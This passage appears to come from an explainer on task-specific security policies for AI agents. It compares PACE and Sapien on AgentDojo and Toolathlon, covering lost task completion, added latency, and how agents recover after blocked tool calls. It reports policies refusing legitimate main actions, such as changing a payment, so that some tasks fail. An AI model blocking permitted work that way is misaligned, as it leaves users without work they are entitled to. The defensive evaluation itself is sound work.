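The two AgentDyn results for PACE are hard to reconcile. On the full benchmark, PACE lowered the agent's score by about three percentage points, but on the smaller sample it halved the number of completed tasks. Li, Wang and colleagues note that the sample had a different mix of tasks, but they don't explain why the drop was so much larger. They also froze benchmark-specific rules and tool descriptions before the final tests. A company would have to prepare rules and descriptions for its own tools, so it should test PACE on its own work before relying on the three-point figure.

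Sapien had little effect on task completion in either benchmark. On AgentDojo, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than without a policy. Few of those tasks require a change of plan, so the Toolathlon result is better evidence for complex work, although it comes from only 80 runs.

Writing detailed policies also takes time. On the full Toolathlon benchmark with Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien spent an average of 148 seconds writing each policy, compared with 28 seconds for a tool list. The average task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without a policy. The delay matters more for short tasks, such as answering a simple email, where a user might not want to wait another minute. AgentDojo tasks took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, and 12 to 62 seconds without it.

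Agents often recovered when Sapien blocked a call in a long task. On Toolathlon, they resolved 84% of blocked actions within one retry. Recovery was less common on AgentDojo, where an allowed call followed only 17 of 54 refusals, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Many of those refusals blocked the main action of the task, such as changing a payment, and the agent had no other way to complete the task.

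### A profile for each task

A task policy limits an agent's access for one request, much as the maker's published profile limits the camera's access. But the maker writes the camera's profile once, for a product whose purpose it knows. If the profile leaves out the update server, customers will notice that updates fail, and the maker can correct the file for everyone.

The office assistant needs a policy for each request, which a model would usually write. If policies caused the assistant to fail between 1% and 5% of its tasks, as Sapien's did on AgentDojo, a company with 200 requests a day would have about two to ten extra failures a day. Employees would notice those failures and probably complain, but they might not notice a policy that allowed too much, because the assistant would still finish its work.

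A company could reduce these errors by reusing policies for common tasks. Tiffany and colleagues suggest saving policy templates to reduce delays, and a person could also review the templates. The template for task B could specify the order of the tools and require the record and recipient to match the sender of the selected message. The harness would fill in the customer's details each time, much as a camera's owner specifies which machine is the local recorder. If the user asked for something that no template covered, the assistant could request approval for a new policy before it started reading.
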